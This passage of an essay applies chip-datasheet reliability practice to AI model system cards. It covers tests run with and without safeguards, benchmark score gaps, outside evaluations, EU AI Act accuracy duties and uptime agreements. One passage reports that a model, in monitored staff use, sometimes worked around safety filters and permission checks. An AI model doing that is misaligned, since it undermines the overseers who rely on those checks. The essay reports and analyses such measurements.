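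Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks researchers who apply for its grants to state exactly what counts as a pass or a fail, and to count unnecessary refusals as failures. Those two requirements would be a good start for the first line of a datasheet.

### The configuration tested and the one sold

AI developers often test a model without some of the parts that customers will get, whereas a chip maker tests the chips it sells. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, describes tests of the model as a coding and computer-use agent without the additional safeguards that run in production. Such tests are a reasonable way to find out what the model itself will do, but customers need results for the model with those safeguards running.

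For the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic tested the model with and without its safeguards. In the main behavioural audit, another model held conversations with the tested model and looked for bad conduct, in about 4,100 investigations. Anthropic also ran a smaller audit, of about 720 investigations, with the safeguards switched on. In the version on general sale, the filters can pass a conversation about cybersecurity to Opus 4.8 and one about biology to Opus 5. Anthropic found that these substitutions made behaviour slightly worse on several measures.

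For a reliability figure, the substitution works like a second part inside the same package. If the filters redirect a share r of a customer's demands, then

p = (1 − r) × p_main + r × p_substitute

where p_main and p_substitute are the two models' failure probabilities on the demands that each one handles. Suppose these are 4% and 10%. A law firm with almost no redirected demands would see a rate of 4%, while a security company with 30% redirected would see 5.8%. The supplier knows r on average, but each customer has its own.

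Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the version released in November, states that its scores are with safeguards on unless otherwise noted. It gives the previous version's score for each test but no error bars. The comparisons need care because each laboratory's score on one cybersecurity test comes from a different set of tasks. The ranking on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, also depends on the grading method. Fable 5.2 beats Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2% when graders use a list of criteria, but loses when they compare the two models' work directly. API customers have to set up the substitution themselves, so two customers may run different configurations under the same model name.

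The configuration also includes the test equipment. Anthropic describes a task in which an agent has to fit a statistical model. Some language models begin by installing a large collection of standard software, which works if the machine has plenty of memory. Otherwise, the machine runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its own code. Other language models write the mathematics from scratch and succeed on either machine. Failure on this task therefore depends on both the language model and the computer, as a chip's failure depends on both the chip and its cooling.

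Together, such choices can change a score substantially. The Fable 5.1 card gives Mythos 5.1 a net score of 0.57 on AA-Omniscience, the test of factual questions that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Artificial Analysis' figures for Fable 5.1, 67.2% right and 23.8% wrong, give a net score of 0.43. Anthropic used only the public questions and the version with fewer safeguards, and either could account for much of the gap. Both scores may be correct, but a buyer who saw only one would think the score was known more precisely than it is.

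Cards can also contain ordinary mistakes. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June and corrected it two days later, changing the reasoning setting for one result from "max effort" to "high effort" and the model's name on several charts. It listed the corrections at the front of the card, as a chip maker lists corrections in a datasheet's revision history.

### Rates from real use

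Most figures in these cards come from tests, but a few come from actual use. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found cases in which the model worked around safety filters or permission checks. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions (single outputs from the model).

That has the form of a component reliability figure, with a unit, a kind of failure and an upper limit. But it covers only use by Anthropic's staff, whose work may differ a lot from a customer's, and counts only the cases that the monitoring caught. The limit is also per completion, so if an agent produces 100 completions in a task, a limit of one in 10,000 allows up to one task in 100 to contain such a case.

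OpenAI's forecasts of forbidden content per 100,000 turns, described earlier, are the other clear example. The company is more cautious about its next model. Six days after releasing OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added to the section on alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". This is correct, but a test in one setting can still support a figure for that setting.

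Third parties can also measure a model on their own users' work. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built CursorBench from the coding tasks of its staff and customers and runs it in the same software that customers use. In Cursor's tests, Fable 5.1 scored 73.4% at the highest reasoning setting and 68.0% at medium. These scores are probably more informative for a programmer who uses Cursor than the other coding results, because both the tasks and the configuration resemble real use.

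### Outside checks and surveys of disclosure

Developers run most of these tests themselves. According to METR's (2026) summary of an assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR, an outside evaluator, ten business days of access to the model, its models' scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR ran only a small number of its own tests. There was no payment, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version.

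The main capabilities table in the system card has 14 rows. The rest of the card covers many more tests, but judging by the number 212, a supplier seems to have far more data than a buyer sees and to choose which results to feature. A chip maker has less choice because industry standards fix the usual tests in advance. A model supplier could get the same protection against selective reporting by announcing its list of tests before running them.

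OpenAI has proposed a list of what a report on an outside evaluation should state when it compares systems, including the tasks, tools, scoring method, harness (the software that lets a model act as an agent), budget and known limitations. Much of the list overlaps with the headings in IEEE 1413, the standard for reliability predictions. Those headings also include the intended use of the result and its statistical confidence, which a buyer would want added to OpenAI's list.

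The broadest survey of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on 100 indicators of what they make public. In the December 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues found that the average score had fallen to 40, from 58 the year before. Disclosure varied widely among companies in the same business, from 95 for IBM to 14 each for xAI and Midjourney. The index covers training data, computing power and effects on society as well as test results, so a high score does not mean that a company publishes usable failure rates.

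### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act goes further than any of these voluntary practices, but only for AI systems it treats as high-risk, in areas such as hiring, credit and education. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their life. The supplier must declare the level of accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires those instructions to also describe foreseeable circumstances that could change the expected accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups of people.

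The declared accuracy corresponds to the failure rate in component reliability data, and the foreseeable circumstances correspond to the operating conditions. However, the Act does not set a minimum accuracy. Neither article prescribes a confidence level or a number of tests, so a supplier could declare a system "95% accurate" after testing it on 100 cases or 100,000.

The duty also falls on whoever supplies the finished system. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on another company's language model has to declare the tool's accuracy, even if the model's developer has published nothing about recruitment. The Act separately obliges developers of general-purpose models to give such firms information about a model's capabilities and limits. Placing the duty on the firm makes technical sense, because it knows the operational profile and can test the complete system.

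The original timetable applied the high-risk rules to most such systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

### Reasons for publishing less

Suppliers have some good reasons for not stating a failure rate for a general-purpose model. The most basic is that they don't know what a customer will use it for. They could still publish failure counts for each domain, or a failure rate for their own chatbots, whose use they know.

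Another reason is that measurement methods are young. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) warned that many test suites were poor indicators of a model's capabilities or safety. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, calls the measurement of AI safety "still relatively immature". Both descriptions are fair, but chip makers have published handbook predictions for sixty years despite much larger errors than they would like. A weak method is a reason to explain how the figure was produced and to give a wide interval, but less of a reason to omit the interval when five runs per task already exist.

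It is difficult to produce a reliability figure before the next model is released. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so Fable 5 was the newest for 84 days and Fable 5.1 for 69. A figure that took three months to produce would arrive too late. However, the audit already covers some 4,100 investigations, more than the 2,800 conversations needed for the billing service's acceptance test. Having people check the results would take extra time, since other models do most of the grading in the audit.

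A supplier's lawyers have reason to be cautious about publishing an error rate, because a court might treat it as a promise about the product, and a company with hundreds of millions of users would have many who received wrong answers. Chip makers handle this risk by stating conditions and confidence levels and by limiting their liability in the terms of sale. A statement such as "fewer than 2.5% severe failures in this test, at 95% confidence" describes a past result and is not a promise about any particular answer. Some legal risk would remain, especially if customers' use resembled the test and their results were much worse.

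Suppliers can also point out that public measures encourage gaming. Anthropic notes that researchers have repeatedly found AI tests easy to game. Unlike a chip in an oven test, a model can learn the answers to a published benchmark, even by accident. ArXivMath tries to prevent this by taking new problems each month from recent mathematics papers. Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3% on the 49 problems from June 2026, but its training data also extend to June, and Anthropic could not rule out an overlap. Keeping the questions private avoids the problem, but buyers must then trust whoever holds them. A customer's best protection is probably to test the model on a fresh sample of its own demands, which the supplier has never seen.

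Each company also has its own commercial reason to leave out error rates. The first to report that its model is "wrong on 5% of ordinary questions" would look worse than rivals that publish no figure, even if its model were the best. Chip makers overcame this problem partly because large buyers insisted on figures from every supplier. Buyers of language models could do the same in their contracts.

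### Service agreements

When a contract for a hosted model includes a reliability figure, it is usually for uptime, the share of time that the service responds. Providers typically promise 99.9%, which allows about 43 minutes of interruption in a 30-day month, and usually credit the customer's bill if they miss the target. Uptime does not measure whether the answers are correct. OpenAI has warned users in its terms for years that output may not always be accurate and that they should not rely on it as their only source.

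If a company has 100,000 support conversations a month, spread evenly over time, 99.9% uptime means interruptions affect about 100 of them. If the model fails on 5% of conversations, about 5,000 customers get a bad result, and the agreement does not cover these failures.

Contracts often specify uptime because a computer can measure it and both sides will get the same result. A promise about correct answers would need an agreed definition of failure, an agreed judge, a random sample of real conversations and a margin for chance. For example, a supplier might promise a failure rate of at most 5%, with the two sides judging 400 conversations a month. If the true rate is exactly 5%, the sample will contain more than 20 failures in about 44% of months, and the supplier would owe a penalty in those months even though the service met its specification. Setting the trigger at 28 failures, or 7%,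 would reduce such penalties to about one month in twenty, but the customer would have to accept that a true rate of 6% would usually go unpenalised.
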